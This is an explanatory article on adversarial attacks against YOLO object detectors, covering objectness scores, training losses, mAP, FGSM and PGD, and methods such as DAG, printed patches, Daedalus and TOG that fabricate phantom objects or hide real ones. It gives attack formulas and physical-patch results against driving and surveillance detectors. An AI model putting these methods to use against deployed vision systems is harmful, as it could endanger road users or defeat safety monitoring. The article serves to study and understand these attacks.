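# Objectness-loss attacks that induce false positives in YOLO object detectors

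## How a YOLO detector decides that an object is present

An object detector is a neural network that takes in an image and lists the objects in it, giving each one a bounding box (a rectangle marking its location), a class label such as "car" or "person", and a score between 0 and 1. YOLO is a family of fast detectors that began with *You Only Look Once* (2015), by Redmon, Divvala and colleagues. Engineers use its descendants for driving, surveillance and other work on live video. Many YOLO versions compute an objectness score for every place in the image. This score estimates whether any object is there, and it is separate from the estimate of what the object is.

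An attacker can raise the objectness score across a whole image by altering it slightly, often by less than a person would notice. The detector then reports objects that do not exist. Some papers call these false positives phantom, ghost or fabricated objects, and an attack that produces them is a fabrication attack. A hiding attack makes the detector miss objects that are present. How either attack works depends on how the network turns pixels into its final list of detections.

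### Candidate boxes, objectness and confidence

A YOLO network predicts a number of candidate boxes that depends only on the size of the image, not on what it shows, and most of those boxes correspond to no object. The 2015 version divided the image into a 7 × 7 grid and predicted two boxes per cell, so every image got 98 candidate boxes.

Later versions predict far more candidate boxes. YOLOv3 (Redmon and Farhadi, 2018) uses three grids of different fineness, with three boxes in each cell. Each box starts from an anchor, a preset width and height that the network adjusts. An input of 416 × 416 pixels gives grids of 13, 26 and 52 cells a side, and so 3 × (13² + 26² + 52²) = 10,647 candidate boxes, the figure given in *Daedalus* (2019), a paper on attacking the last stage of detection. YOLOv4 (Bochkovskiy, Wang and Liao, 2020) and YOLOv5 kept the same output stage. At YOLOv5's usual 640 ×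 640 pixels, the grids have 80, 40 and 20 cells a side, which makes 25,200 boxes.

For a model that knows the 80 classes of COCO, a standard collection of labelled photographs, each candidate box consists of 85 numbers:

- four for position: the centre, the width and the height
- one objectness score, the predicted probability that the box contains an object of any class
- 80 class probabilities, each the predicted probability that the object belongs to that class, supposing there is an object

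The network maps the raw objectness output to a value between 0 and 1 with the logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. It does the same to each class output separately, so the 80 class probabilities need not sum to 1. Redmon and Farhadi chose this to handle datasets with overlapping labels, where one box can be both "woman" and "person".

The number that settles a box's fate is its confidence. Write $\hat C_i$ for the objectness score of box $i$ and $\hat p_i^c$ for its probability for class $c$. Then

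$$\text{confidence}_i = \hat C_i \cdot \max_c \hat p_i^c .$$

A box with objectness 0.9 and a "car" probability of 0.8 has confidence 0.72. Since no class probability exceeds 1, confidence can never exceed objectness. A box with objectness 0.2 stays at or below 0.2 even if the network is certain that the object, if there is one, is a car. (In the 2015 paper the word "confidence" meant the objectness number alone, and its target value also reflected how well the box fitted the object.)

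A short piece of ordinary code, with no learned components, filters this table to produce the final list. Given a confidence threshold $T$ and an overlap threshold $T_{\text{IoU}}$, *Phantom Sponges* (Shapira, Zolfi et al., 2022) describes the procedure as follows.

1. Discard every candidate box whose objectness score does not exceed $T$.
2. Compute the confidence of each remaining box and discard those that do not exceed $T$.
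3. Sort the survivors by confidence.
4. Move the top box to the final list. Delete every other box of the same class that overlaps it by more than $T_{\text{IoU}}$.
5. Repeat step 4 on what remains until no boxes are left.

Steps 3 to 5 are called non-maximum suppression (NMS), and their running time grows with the number of boxes that reach them. NMS measures overlap by intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two boxes share divided by the area they cover together. Suppose three candidate boxes of class "car" sit on one real car, with confidences 0.90, 0.75 and 0.40. The 0.90 box goes on the list. If the 0.75 box overlaps it with an IoU of 0.8, NMS deletes the 0.75 box as a duplicate. If the 0.40 box overlaps both with an IoU of 0.3, it survives, and the detector reports a second car.

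NMS does not check whether a box contains an object. A box that scores above the threshold and overlaps no other box always reaches the output, so the confidence filters have to remove empty boxes. They do this well on ordinary images. Shapira and colleagues ran a small YOLOv5 model on driving photographs with the usual defaults, $T = 0.25$ and $T_{\text{IoU}} = 0.45$, and on average the filters passed about 80 of the 25,200 boxes and removed the rest, more than 99.6 per cent, before NMS.

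Other detectors reject the background differently. SSD, a 2016 detector that, like YOLO, is "one-stage" (it does everything in one pass), has no objectness score. It treats "background" as one more class, and the probabilities of all the classes, including background, sum to 1. A box counts as an object when the probability of some real class is high enough. In two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN, a small network first scores anchor boxes for objectness and proposes the high-scoring ones as regions. A second stage then labels each region as a class or as "background" and refines its position. YOLOv8 and a number of other YOLO models since 2023 also have no separate objectness score. Ultralytics, the company behind YOLOv5, now recommends one of the newer models, YOLO26, for new projects, though YOLOv5 is still widely used.

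### The training loss

Training determines what the objectness score means. People draw and label boxes around the objects in many thousands of images. The training program then compares these labels with the network's full table of candidate boxes, before any threshold or NMS is applied. It computes a single number for how wrong the table is, called the loss, and slightly adjusts the network's weights to lower it.

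The training program first matches candidate boxes to labelled objects. In Redmon and Farhadi's YOLOv3, each object gets one assigned box, the one whose anchor overlaps the object best. Nearly all the others are background boxes, with a target objectness of 0. The objectness loss skips boxes whose anchor overlaps an object by more than 0.5 but isn't the best match. YOLOv5 can assign several boxes to one object.

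Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *TOG*, a paper on attacking detectors, write the YOLOv3 loss compactly. Let $S$ be the number of candidate boxes, and let $\mathbb{1}_i$ equal 1 if box $i$ is an assigned box and 0 if it is not. Hats mark predictions. The basic penalty is binary cross-entropy,

$$\ell(y, q) = -\,y \log q - (1-y)\log(1-q),$$

which is near zero when the prediction $q$ is close to the target $y$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches the opposite extreme. The objectness loss has one sum over assigned boxes and one over background boxes:

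$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}_i\, \ell(1, \hat C_i), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} = \sum_{i=1}^{S} (1-\mathbb{1}_i)\, \ell(0, \hat C_i).$$

The classification loss compares each class probability with its target $p_i^c$, which is 1 for the true class and 0 otherwise:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}} = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}_i \sum_{c} \ell(p_i^c, \hat p_i^c).$$

The localization loss adds up squared errors in the position of the box. Put its centre $(x, y)$, width $w$ and height $h$ into one list of four numbers, $u = (x, y, \sqrt{w}, \sqrt{h})$. The square roots make an error of a given size count for more in a small box than in a large one. Then

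$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \mathbb{1}_i \sum_{k=1}^{4} (u_{i,k} - \hat u_{i,k})^2 .$$

The total is a weighted sum:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}} + \lambda_{\text{noobj}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{noobj}} + \lambda_{\text{loc}}\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{cls}}.$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}_i$ multiplies both the localization and the classification terms. A background box has no true position or class against which to compare its 84 outputs other than objectness. Redmon and Farhadi state that a box without an object incurs no loss for coordinates or class, "only objectness". In a 416-pixel image with one labelled object, one box enters the localization and classification sums, and up to 10,646 boxes enter the background sum.

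The loss terms are weighted because background boxes far outnumber the boxes assigned to objects. With natural logarithms, a background box that scores 0.01 adds about 0.01 to the loss, so ten thousand of them add about 100, while an assigned box that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1. Redmon and colleagues reported in 2015 that the many empty cells pushed all scores towards zero and could make training diverge. They set the weight on empty boxes to 0.5 and the weight on position to 5. In YOLOv5, Ultralytics also weights the objectness loss by grid, at 4.0, 1.0 and 0.4 from the finest to the coarsest.

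Redmon and Farhadi also tried focal loss, a loss function another group had designed to keep easy background boxes from dominating training. It lowered accuracy by about 2 points. They suspected, but were not sure, that the separate objectness score had already dealt with the problem.

YOLOv4 keeps this structure and changes the position term. In the version that Choi and Tian (2022) give in *Adversarial Attack and Defense of YOLO Detectors in Autonomous Driving Scenarios*, the localization loss for an assigned box is the complete-IoU loss,

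$$1 - \text{IoU} + \frac{\rho^2}{d^2} + \alpha v,$$

where $\rho$ is the distance between the centres of the predicted and true boxes, $d$ is the diagonal of the smallest rectangle that encloses both, $v$ measures the mismatch in their proportions and $\alpha$ is a weight. The two objectness sums and the classification sum are the same as in YOLOv3.

### Precision, recall and mean average precision

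Papers on detectors, and on attacks against them, mostly report one number, mean average precision (mAP). It rests on two simpler measures. Precision is the share of reported boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of real objects that the detector found:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN}.$$

Here $TP$ counts correct detections (true positives), $FP$ false positives and $FN$ missed objects. A detection is correct if it has the same class as a labelled object and their IoU reaches a threshold, often 0.5. Each object can match only one detection, so a duplicate counts as a false positive.

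Average precision (AP) combines precision and recall for one class. The evaluator pools the detections of that class from all test images, sorts them from highest to lowest confidence, and computes precision and recall as each detection is added. AP is the area under the resulting precision-recall curve. Because the raw curve zigzags, evaluators usually smooth it by taking, at each recall level, the highest precision reached at that level or any higher one. According to *Localization Recall Precision (LRP)* (2018), a critique of AP, the PASCAL VOC 2007 benchmark then averaged precision over 11 evenly spaced recall levels, and COCO uses 101. Averaging AP over classes gives mAP, which COCO also averages over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

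Suppose a test set contains ten cars and a detector finds all ten with confidence 0.8 and no false positives, so its AP is 1. Adding ninety false cars at confidence 0.3 leaves AP at 1, because they rank below all ten real cars and precision starts to fall only after recall has reached 1.

Give the same ninety false cars a confidence of 0.95 instead and they come first. The first real car is entry 91, where precision is 1/91. The tenth is entry 100, where precision is 10/100, the best value anywhere on the curve. Smoothing carries that 0.1 back to every lower level of recall, and AP is 0.1. (Without smoothing it would be about 0.06.)

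| Ten real cars, and… | Boxes shown at threshold 0.25 | Precision of those boxes | Recall | AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all found at 0.8, no false cars | 10 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| all found at 0.8, ninety false cars at 0.3 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 1 |
| all found at 0.8, ninety false cars at 0.95 | 100 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| one found at 0.8, nine missed, no false cars | 1 | 1 | 0.1 | about 0.1 |

The two middle rows would look equally cluttered on screen, with a hundred boxes for ten cars, yet AP is perfect in one and very low in the other. The last two rows have nearly the same AP, but one has many false cars and the other has almost no detections. A fall in mAP therefore does not measure the number of false positives, and a steady mAP does not rule them out.

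Redmon and Farhadi complained in 2018 that in mAP "all that matters is per-class rank ordering". In *Beyond mAP*, Jena, Zhornyak and colleagues (2022) found systems that benefit from this. They studied models that outline objects pixel by pixel, which are also scored with mAP, and compared ordinary NMS with a softer variant that lowers the scores of duplicates instead of deleting them. The softer variant added 5 correct detections and 286 false positives, and AP did not penalise the extra false positives.

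*Benchmarking Vendor-Guided Optimizations on Edge NPUs* (Jo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that the official YOLOv5 code uses a confidence threshold of 0.001 to measure accuracy and 0.25 to make ordinary predictions. A published mAP is therefore based on many more boxes than a user sees. The accuracy run also keeps at most 300 boxes per image, so if more than 300 false boxes outrank a real one, the real one is dropped and recall falls as well. Measuring how many phantom objects an attack creates requires counting them at the threshold in actual use.

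### Small changes to the image: ε, FGSM and PGD

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input that someone computes in order to make a network go wrong. For an image $x$ the attacker looks for a perturbation $\delta$ such that the network errs on $x' = x + \delta$, while $\delta$ stays small enough to escape notice. The usual limit is the perturbation budget ε, the largest change allowed to any single pixel value:

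$$\max_j |\delta_j| \le \varepsilon .$$

Pixel values normally range from 0 to 255, so ε = 8 lets each value change by up to about 3 per cent of the range. Some papers rescale pixels to between 0 and 1, where the same budget is 0.031. Others limit the Euclidean size of the perturbation over the whole image. Shapira and colleagues do this, so their values of 30 and 70 are not comparable with a per-pixel limit of 8.

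The standard ways to find $\delta$ use the same methods as training, which changes the weights to lower the loss, but they hold the weights fixed and change the image instead. Chow and colleagues describe this as reversing the training process. The attacker computes the gradient $\nabla_x \mathcal{L}$, which gives, for every pixel value, how fast the loss would rise if that value went up a little.

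The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) uses the gradient once:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x)\big).$$

The attack raises each pixel value by the full budget ε where the gradient is positive and lowers it by ε where the gradient is negative. For small changes $\delta_j$, the loss rises by roughly $\sum_j g_j \delta_j$, where $g_j$ is the gradient at value $j$. If no $\delta_j$ may exceed ε in size, this sum is largest when each $\delta_j$ equals ε with the sign of $g_j$, so the attack needs only the sign of the gradient. The rise is then roughly $\varepsilon \sum_j |g_j|$. A colour image of 640 × 640 pixels has 1,228,800 values, so the total rise can be large even though each value contributes very little.

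That estimate holds only close to the original image, and after a full step of size ε the gradient may point elsewhere. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient each time:

$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big(x'_t + \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big(\nabla_x \mathcal{L}(x'_t)\big)\Big), \qquad x'_0 = x .$$

Here α is the step size, and the projection $\Pi_{x,\varepsilon}$ clips each value to within ε of the original. PGD with a single step of size ε is FGSM. Choi and Tian used ten steps of size 1, with ε set to 2, 4, 6 and 8. Chow and colleagues also used ten steps, with ε about 8 and a step size of about 2 on the 0 to 255 scale.

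The plus sign makes the loss rise, which pushes the output away from the correct labels. To get a particular wrong output, an attacker can instead compute the loss against false labels that describe it and step with a minus sign. The formulas work with any loss that has a gradient, whether it is the whole training loss or one part of it. An attack that uses only the objectness part is an objectness-loss attack.

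Both methods assume white-box access, because computing the gradient requires the model's weights. *A Survey and Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks in Object Detection* (Nguyen, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) defines a white-box attacker as one with complete knowledge of the model, including its architecture, weights and gradients. A black-box attacker, who lacks that knowledge, may compute the perturbation on a substitute model and hope that it also works on the target. The white-box assumption is fairly realistic for YOLO because anyone can download the standard weights, so an attacker can get the weights of any product that uses them unchanged. It is less realistic when a company has trained the model on its own data and kept the weights private. The formulas also assume that the attacker can change the pixels after the camera has captured the image. Changing a real scene so that the camera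 records the right pattern is harder, since lighting, distance and angle all alter what reaches the network.

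## 2017 to 2020: from changing class labels to creating false objects

Researchers developed FGSM and similar methods on image classifiers, which give a single label to a whole image. A classifier can fail only by giving the wrong label, so an attack on it needs only a classification loss. The first attacks on detectors kept that loss and applied it to many regions of the image at once.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Examples for Semantic Segmentation and Object Detection*, treated detection as a long list of classification problems, one for each region the detector proposes. They tested their method, Dense Adversary Generation (DAG), on Faster R-CNN. It works like this:

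1. Collect many more proposals than usual. The first stage of Faster R-CNN has its own NMS step, and raising its overlap threshold from 0.70 to 0.90 increases the average from about 300 proposals per image to about 3,000.
2. Keep only proposals that lie on a real object, meaning an IoU above 0.1 with the object and a score above 0.1 for its class.
3. Shuffle the list of classes at random, so that every true class $l_n$ gets a false partner $l'_n$.
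4. Change the image in small steps to lower the loss

$$L = \sum_{n} \big[ f_{l_n}(x, t_n) - f_{l'_n}(x, t_n) \big],$$

where $f_c(x, t_n)$ is the raw score of proposal $t_n$ for class $c$. Lowering $L$ pulls down the score of the true class and pushes up the score of the false one. At each step only the proposals that still have their correct label contribute to the gradient. The attack ends when none remain, or after 150 steps. On average it needed fewer than 50.

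The attack uses extra proposals because perturbing the image changes which regions the first stage proposes, and Xie and colleagues found that the network could often label the new regions correctly. With 3,000 proposals, almost any new box lies within a few pixels of one that the attack has already targeted.

DAG reduced the mAP of four versions of Faster R-CNN on the PASCAL VOC 2007 test set from 58.7–72.1 to 2.0–5.9. Shuffling the rows and columns of the perturbation brought mAP back to within half a point of normal, so the damage came from the pattern and not from the amount of noise. A perturbation computed on one version of Faster R-CNN also transferred poorly to another with a different feature-extracting network, lowering its mAP only from 69.1 to 66.0.

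Li, Tian and colleagues (2018), in *Robust Adversarial Perturbation on Deep Proposal-based Models*, went after the first stage instead. Many two-stage detectors share the same few designs for it, so an attack on that stage might work on all of them. Their loss has two parts. Let $s_j$ be the first stage's score for proposal $j$, which is an objectness score, and let $z_j$ equal 1 if the proposal overlaps a real object by more than 0.1 and scores above 0.4, and 0 otherwise. The label loss is

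$$L_{\text{label}} = \sum_j z_j \log(s_j),$$

and lowering it drives the scores of good proposals towards 0. The shape loss is a localization loss. It pushes the predicted shift and scaling of each good proposal towards an absurd target of 100,000, so that any proposal that survives ends up in the wrong place. For a Faster R-CNN whose own first stage they had attacked, mAP at an IoU of 0.5 fell from 59.2 to 5.1. They also added together perturbations from five networks and tried the sum on R-FCN, a detector whose weights they had not used, and its mAP fell from 60.1 to 47.0.

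Chow, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Object Detection Through An Adversarial Lens*, later sorted these attacks by the part of the training loss they exploit. DAG uses the classification loss, and the 2018 attack uses the objectness and localization losses. They also pointed out that DAG cannot be applied directly to one-stage detectors such as YOLO, because it has to manipulate the proposal stage.

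Both attacks could produce false positives, but only as a by-product. When DAG turns a dog into a train, the evaluator counts one missed dog and one false train. Both methods select boxes by their overlap with a real object, so neither loss has a term for background regions such as empty road or sky. The DAG formula would have allowed such a term, because Faster R-CNN has a background class and an attacker could have given background regions a false label such as "bus". Xie and colleagues left those regions unchanged to simplify the implementation. They did show one image, made for a network that labels every pixel, that looks meaningless to a person but in which the network found objects.

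### Objectness as a way to hide objects

The next attacks targeted YOLO with printed patterns placed in front of a camera, mainly to hide objects. In *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018) attacked YOLOv2, which divided their images into a 19 × 19 grid and predicted five boxes per cell, or 1,805 in all. To hide a stop sign, they minimised the highest "stop sign" probability in any box. They randomly rotated and moved the sign in the image during optimisation, because early patterns had stopped working as soon as the sign moved. They also penalised colours that a printer cannot reproduce and abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels.

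They printed the result either as a poster covering the whole sign or as two stickers, then filmed it while approaching from 30 feet away. With the poster, YOLOv2 missed the sign in 85.6 per cent of frames indoors and 72.5 per cent outdoors, and with the stickers it missed it in 85.0 and 63.5 per cent. The same videos also fooled Faster R-CNN, though much less reliably outdoors, where it missed the sign in 40.2 per cent of frames with the poster and 18.9 per cent with the stickers.

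The same paper contains a short experiment with the opposite goal, which Eykholt and colleagues called a creation attack. They wanted a sticker that would make YOLOv2 report a stop sign on a bare wall. Hiding an object takes only one low score, since confidence is a product, but creating one takes two high ones. They therefore planned the optimisation in two stages. It would first raise the objectness score of a box until it passed 0.2, and then leave objectness alone and raise the box's "stop sign" probability. Their detector kept any box with a confidence above 0.1, so an objectness of 0.2 and a class probability above 0.5 would be enough. (The formula they printed does not quite match this description. Read literally, it counts the class probability only while objectness is still below 0.2, and becomes constant afterwards.)

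Eykholt and colleagues stuck several copies of the pattern on a cupboard and an office wall and filmed them from within 10 feet. YOLOv2 reported stop signs in 25 to 79 per cent of the frames, depending on the video. They called the results preliminary. They had spent much less time on this attack than on the hiding attack, and it was more sensitive to the size of the sticker, its surroundings and the movement of the camera. They suggested that someone could use such stickers for denial of service, flooding a road-sign detector with signs that do not exist.

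Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019), in *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, asked directly which score is best to attack. They designed a printed square about 40 cm across that a person could hold in front of the body to avoid detection by YOLOv2. Besides the terms for printable colours and smoothness, their loss contained one term that came in three versions:

- the highest objectness score in the image
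- the probability of the class "person"
- the product of the two

They tested the patches digitally on photographs of pedestrians, using the people that YOLOv2 found in the unaltered photographs at a threshold of 0.4 as the baseline. With a patch of random noise, YOLOv2 still found 87.1 per cent of these people. The class patch reduced this to 77.6 per cent, the product patch to 39.3 per cent and the objectness patch to 26.5 per cent.

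They also noticed that attacking the class score tended to make the detector mistake the person for something else. One of the product patches came to look like a teddy bear, and YOLOv2 detected it as one. Such a patch would probably work less well on a detector not trained on the class "teddy bear". The objectness patch did not have this problem.

A second comparison gave a different ranking of the three losses. In *Dynamic Adversarial Patch for Evading Object Detection Models*, Hoory, Shapira and colleagues (2020) displayed patches on flat screens mounted on the back and side of a parked car, switching patches as the camera moved around it. They tested the same losses on YOLOv2 and measured the share of video frames in which the detector did not detect a car. The table compares their main results with those of Thys and colleagues, which are converted into the share of people missed.

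| Test on YOLOv2 | Objectness loss | Class loss | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thys and colleagues: people missed, % | 73.5 | 22.4 | 60.7 |
| Hoory and colleagues: frames without a "car", camera moving through 90°, % | 40 | 41.3 | 80 |
| The same, also suppressing "bus" and "truck", % | 44.3 | 35.2 | 72 |
| The same as the second row, outdoors in sunlight, % | 15 | 21.6 | 23.2 |

These results do not establish which loss hides objects best. Part of the disagreement comes from the measure. In the second row, a frame in which YOLOv2 calls the car a bus counts as a success, which favours the class loss. In the third row, Hoory and colleagues trained the patches to suppress all three vehicle labels and counted a frame as a success only if none of them appeared. There the objectness loss does better than the class loss, though the product still does best. The tests were also small, with patches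 trained on 471 frames of one car in an underground car park, and the results varied widely. With the camera on the left side of the car, a single objectness patch never worked, while a single product patch worked in 90 per cent of frames.

Hoory and colleagues' next experiment is more useful for understanding false positives. They took one image of the car, added the patches digitally and, for each cell of YOLO's grid, summed the objectness scores of its five boxes. The class patches left these sums unchanged, and YOLOv2 still drew a box around the car but labelled it "person". The objectness patches lowered the sums across all the cells, and the detector reported nothing. The product patches barely changed objectness, which surprised the researchers. They concluded that the class score was easier to lower than objectness.

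Two small screens had thus lowered the objectness score in every part of the picture, including parts that showed no car. An attacker who can do that might also be able to raise the score everywhere.

### Raising scores in the background

Li, Bian and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Vulnerability of Single Shot Module in Object Detectors*, wrote that earlier attacks had aimed only at reducing correct detections. That overlooks the creation attack of Eykholt and colleagues, which appears in a paper they cite, but it is a fair description of the rest. Their own attack changes nothing on the objects themselves. It places a few faint patches in the background, at some distance from any object, and optimises them with a loss of three terms. The first lowers the score of the correct class on real objects by raising that of its closest rival, and the second moves the boxes on real objects away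 from their true positions. The third, the false positive class loss, was new:

$$L_{\text{fpc}} = -\sum_j r_j \log\big(s_j^{c'}\big).$$

Here $r_j$ equals 1 for a box that overlaps no real object but overlaps one of the patches by more than 0.1, and 0 for all other boxes. $s_j^{c'}$ is that box's score for its most likely class other than background. Lowering the loss raises this score until the detector treats the empty box as an object. The goal was to rank these boxes above the correct ones, where false positives lower mAP most.

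The formula assumes a background class, as in SSD, and Li and colleagues gave no separate version for YOLO. On two-stage detectors they attacked the first stage, where the only classes are "object" and "background", so the term raises objectness.

The tests covered five two-stage and eight one-stage detectors on 2,000 COCO images, using each of the three terms separately and then together. The mAP values below are at an IoU of 0.5.

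| Detector | No attack | Random noise in the patches | Lower true class | Move true boxes | Raise false positives | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 46.6 | 45.4 | 35.7 | 26.9 | 23.6 | 22.3 |
| YOLOv3 | 49.0 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 33.9 | 32.7 | 33.3 |
| Faster R-CNN (ResNet-152) | 70.0 | 69.1 | 38.3 | 42.3 | 56.0 | 36.8 |

On seven of the eight one-stage detectors, the false positive term did more damage than either of the other two terms. On YOLOv3, it did slightly more damage alone than combined with the others. On four of the five two-stage detectors, it was the weakest of the three, presumably because the second stage examines each false region again and labels many as background.

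Li and colleagues also tried to create false positives of a chosen class, such as pedestrians on an empty road. The mAP of YOLOv2 fell only from 46.6 to 38.7 and that of YOLOv3 from 49.0 to 44.8, and they concluded that the targeted version is harder. These figures are weak evidence for that, because false people can directly lower the average precision of only one of COCO's 80 classes, so even an image crowded with them might lower mAP very little. A count of false people would have been better evidence, but their tables give only mAP.

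### *Daedalus*: too small to merge

If an attack raises the scores of thousands of boxes that overlap heavily, NMS removes most of them as duplicates, and the final list may look almost normal. *Daedalus* (2019) describes an attack on NMS. The simplest version of the attack makes every box very small.

Two boxes of 100 × 100 pixels, one 20 pixels to the right of the other, share 8,000 pixels out of a combined 12,000. Their IoU is 0.67, so NMS at the usual threshold of 0.45 deletes the one with the lower confidence. If both boxes shrink to 15 × 15 pixels around the same centres, they no longer touch, and NMS keeps both.

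The researchers wrote three candidate losses, all of which pull the confidence of every box towards 1. They differ in how they stop the boxes from overlapping. The first loss directly lowers the IoU of each pair of boxes of the same class. With YOLOv3's 10,647 boxes, that can mean up to 57 million pairs. The second shrinks the boxes and also pushes their centres apart. The third only shrinks them:

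$$f_3 = \frac{1}{|\Lambda|} \sum_{\lambda \in \Lambda}\; \underset{i \,:\, \text{top class of } i \,=\, \lambda}{\text{mean}} \left[ \big(\text{confidence}_i - 1\big)^2 + \left( \frac{\hat w_i\, \hat h_i}{W H} \right)^2 \right].$$

Here $\Lambda$ is the set of classes to attack, $\hat w_i$ and $\hat h_i$ are the width and height of box $i$, and $W$ and $H$ are those of the image. The first term in the brackets is zero when objectness and the top class probability are both 1. The second is zero when the box has no area. If $\Lambda$ contains all 80 COCO classes, all 10,647 boxes enter the loss, whether or not an object is near them, whereas DAG used only regions on real objects.

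On ten test images, the third loss was the fastest and succeeded most often, so the researchers used it from then on. It still took about 22 minutes per image because the method also searches for the smallest perturbation that works. The attacker sets a strength γ, the minimum fraction by which the loss must fall from its starting value, so γ = 0.3 requires a drop of at least 30 per cent.

On YOLOv3, at least 90 per cent of the reported boxes were false positives even at γ = 0.1, and the share reached 99.9 per cent at high attack strengths. mAP fell from 45–59 to 0–17.8, and was 0 for every γ above 0.2. Changing the NMS threshold made little difference at high strengths. Soft-NMS, which only lowers the scores of duplicates, did not help either.

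An mAP of zero means that the detector also lost the real objects. This happens because the attack shrinks the predicted boxes. A 15 × 15 box inside a 100 × 100 car has an IoU of about 0.02 with the car, far below the 0.5 needed for a match. The evaluator therefore counts a false positive and a missed car, which lowers both precision and recall.

The strongest settings also needed much larger changes to the image. *Daedalus* sets no per-pixel limit ε. It reports the total size of the perturbation, which for one version of the attack averaged 97 at γ = 0.3, about 1,670 at γ = 0.6 and about 14,400 at γ = 0.9. The values at high strength are therefore not comparable with those of attacks at a fixed ε of 8. The researchers also made a printed poster that produced the effect in an indoor scene. Because it makes many boxes reach and survive NMS, *Daedalus* is a forerunner of the later latency attacks,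 which create false positives to slow a detector down.

### TOG and its two formulas for fabrication

TOG, short for "targeted adversarial objectness gradient", put hiding, fabrication and mislabelling into one method. Chow and colleagues built it on PGD and the detector's own training loss. The attacker chooses a false list of detections $O^*$ and a loss $\mathcal{L}^*$, and updates the image with

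$$x'_{t+1} = \Pi_{x,\varepsilon}\Big( x'_t - \alpha \cdot \text{sign}\big( \nabla_{x'_t}\, \mathcal{L}^*(x'_t; O^*) \big) \Big).$$

The minus sign moves the detector's output towards whatever $O^*$ describes. Three choices give three attacks.

- **Vanishing.** $O^*$ is the empty list and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is the ordinary training loss $\mathcal{L}$. The detector moves towards reporting nothing.
- **Mislabelling.** $O^*$ is the detector's own output on the clean image with the labels changed, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is again $\mathcal{L}$. The attacker can give each object either the class the detector found second most likely or the one it found least likely.
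- **Fabrication.** $O^*$ is the detector's own output on the clean image, unchanged, and $\mathcal{L}^*$ is $-\mathcal{L}$. The two minus signs cancel, so the loss against the correct answer rises.

In the later paper, Chow and colleagues kept the first two attacks and changed the third. There, $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}$ is the whole objectness loss, over both assigned and background boxes, and ∅ is the empty list.

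| Attack | First version | Later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Vanishing | lower $\mathcal{L}$ against ∅ | lower $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}$ against ∅ |
| Fabrication | raise $\mathcal{L}$ against the detector's own output | raise $\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}$ against ∅ |
| Mislabelling | lower $\mathcal{L}$ against wrong labels | lower $\mathcal{L}$ against wrong labels |
| Untargeted | none | raise $\mathcal{L}$ against the true objects |

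The two formulas for vanishing look different but are the same attack. If the list of objects is empty, there are no assigned boxes, and the localization sum, the classification sum and the sum for assigned boxes are all empty too. What remains of the whole training loss is the background sum,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{obj}}(x', \varnothing) = \sum_{i=1}^{S} \ell(0, \hat C_i) = -\sum_{i=1}^{S} \log(1 - \hat C_i),$$

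up to the weight $\lambda_{\text{noobj}}$. That weight is a positive constant and the update uses only the sign of the gradient, so it has no effect.

The two fabrication formulas differ. The first raises every term of the training loss at once. If YOLOv3 detects the only car in an image with an objectness score of 0.9, and the 10,646 background boxes have scores near 0, raising the background sum increases those low scores and creates false objects. Raising the term for the assigned box lowers the car's score, while raising the localization and classification terms moves its box and changes its label. The attack therefore mixes fabrication, hiding and mislabelling, but the background sum probably dominates because it has so many more terms.

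The later version keeps only the objectness term of the loss and labels every box as background, even the one on the car. Raising this loss pushes up all 10,647 objectness scores, including the car's, and no term works against the car's position or class. The vanishing attack lowers the same loss instead of raising it.

Chow and colleagues evidently saw the difference, because the later paper reuses the old fabrication formula as its untargeted attack, with the true objects in place of the detector's own output. They say this attack makes objects vanish, appear or change label at random. The new fabrication formula agrees with the definitions in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues, who describe fabrication as raising the objectness scores of candidate boxes and vanishing as lowering them.

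The best-known TOG results come from the first version, with ε of about 8 on the 0 to 255 scale and ten steps. They are mAP values on the full test sets, and the mislabelling column is for attacks that target the least likely class.

| Dataset and detector | No attack | Vanishing | Fabrication | Mislabelling | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC, YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 83.43 | 0.31 | 1.41 | 1.73 | 14.16 |
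| VOC, YOLOv3 (MobileNet) | 72.51 | 0.58 | 3.37 | 0.45 | 20.44 |
| VOC, SSD300 | 78.09 | 5.58 | 7.34 | 0.78 | 31.80 |
| VOC, SSD512 | 79.83 | 9.90 | 8.34 | 0.77 | 46.17 |
| COCO, YOLOv3 (Darknet-53) | 54.89 | 0.51 | 5.89 | 0.90 | 12.73 |

Every per-image attack severely degraded both YOLOv3 models. SSD, which has no objectness score, held up a little better against vanishing and fabrication, but not against mislabelling. The method therefore works without a separate objectness score, though these results suggest that it may work better on detectors that have one.

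Chow and colleagues explained that vanishing and fabrication produce nearly equal mAP values because vanishing destroys recall, as the detector finds nothing, while fabrication destroys precision. In their example image of fabrication, SSD300 reported many boxes, all with high confidence. But the fabrication formula used for this table also attacks the real objects, so an mAP of 1.41 reflects more than the harm from false positives. The later paper adds a separate success rate for each attack. For vanishing, it is the share of originally detected objects that no box covers after the attack.

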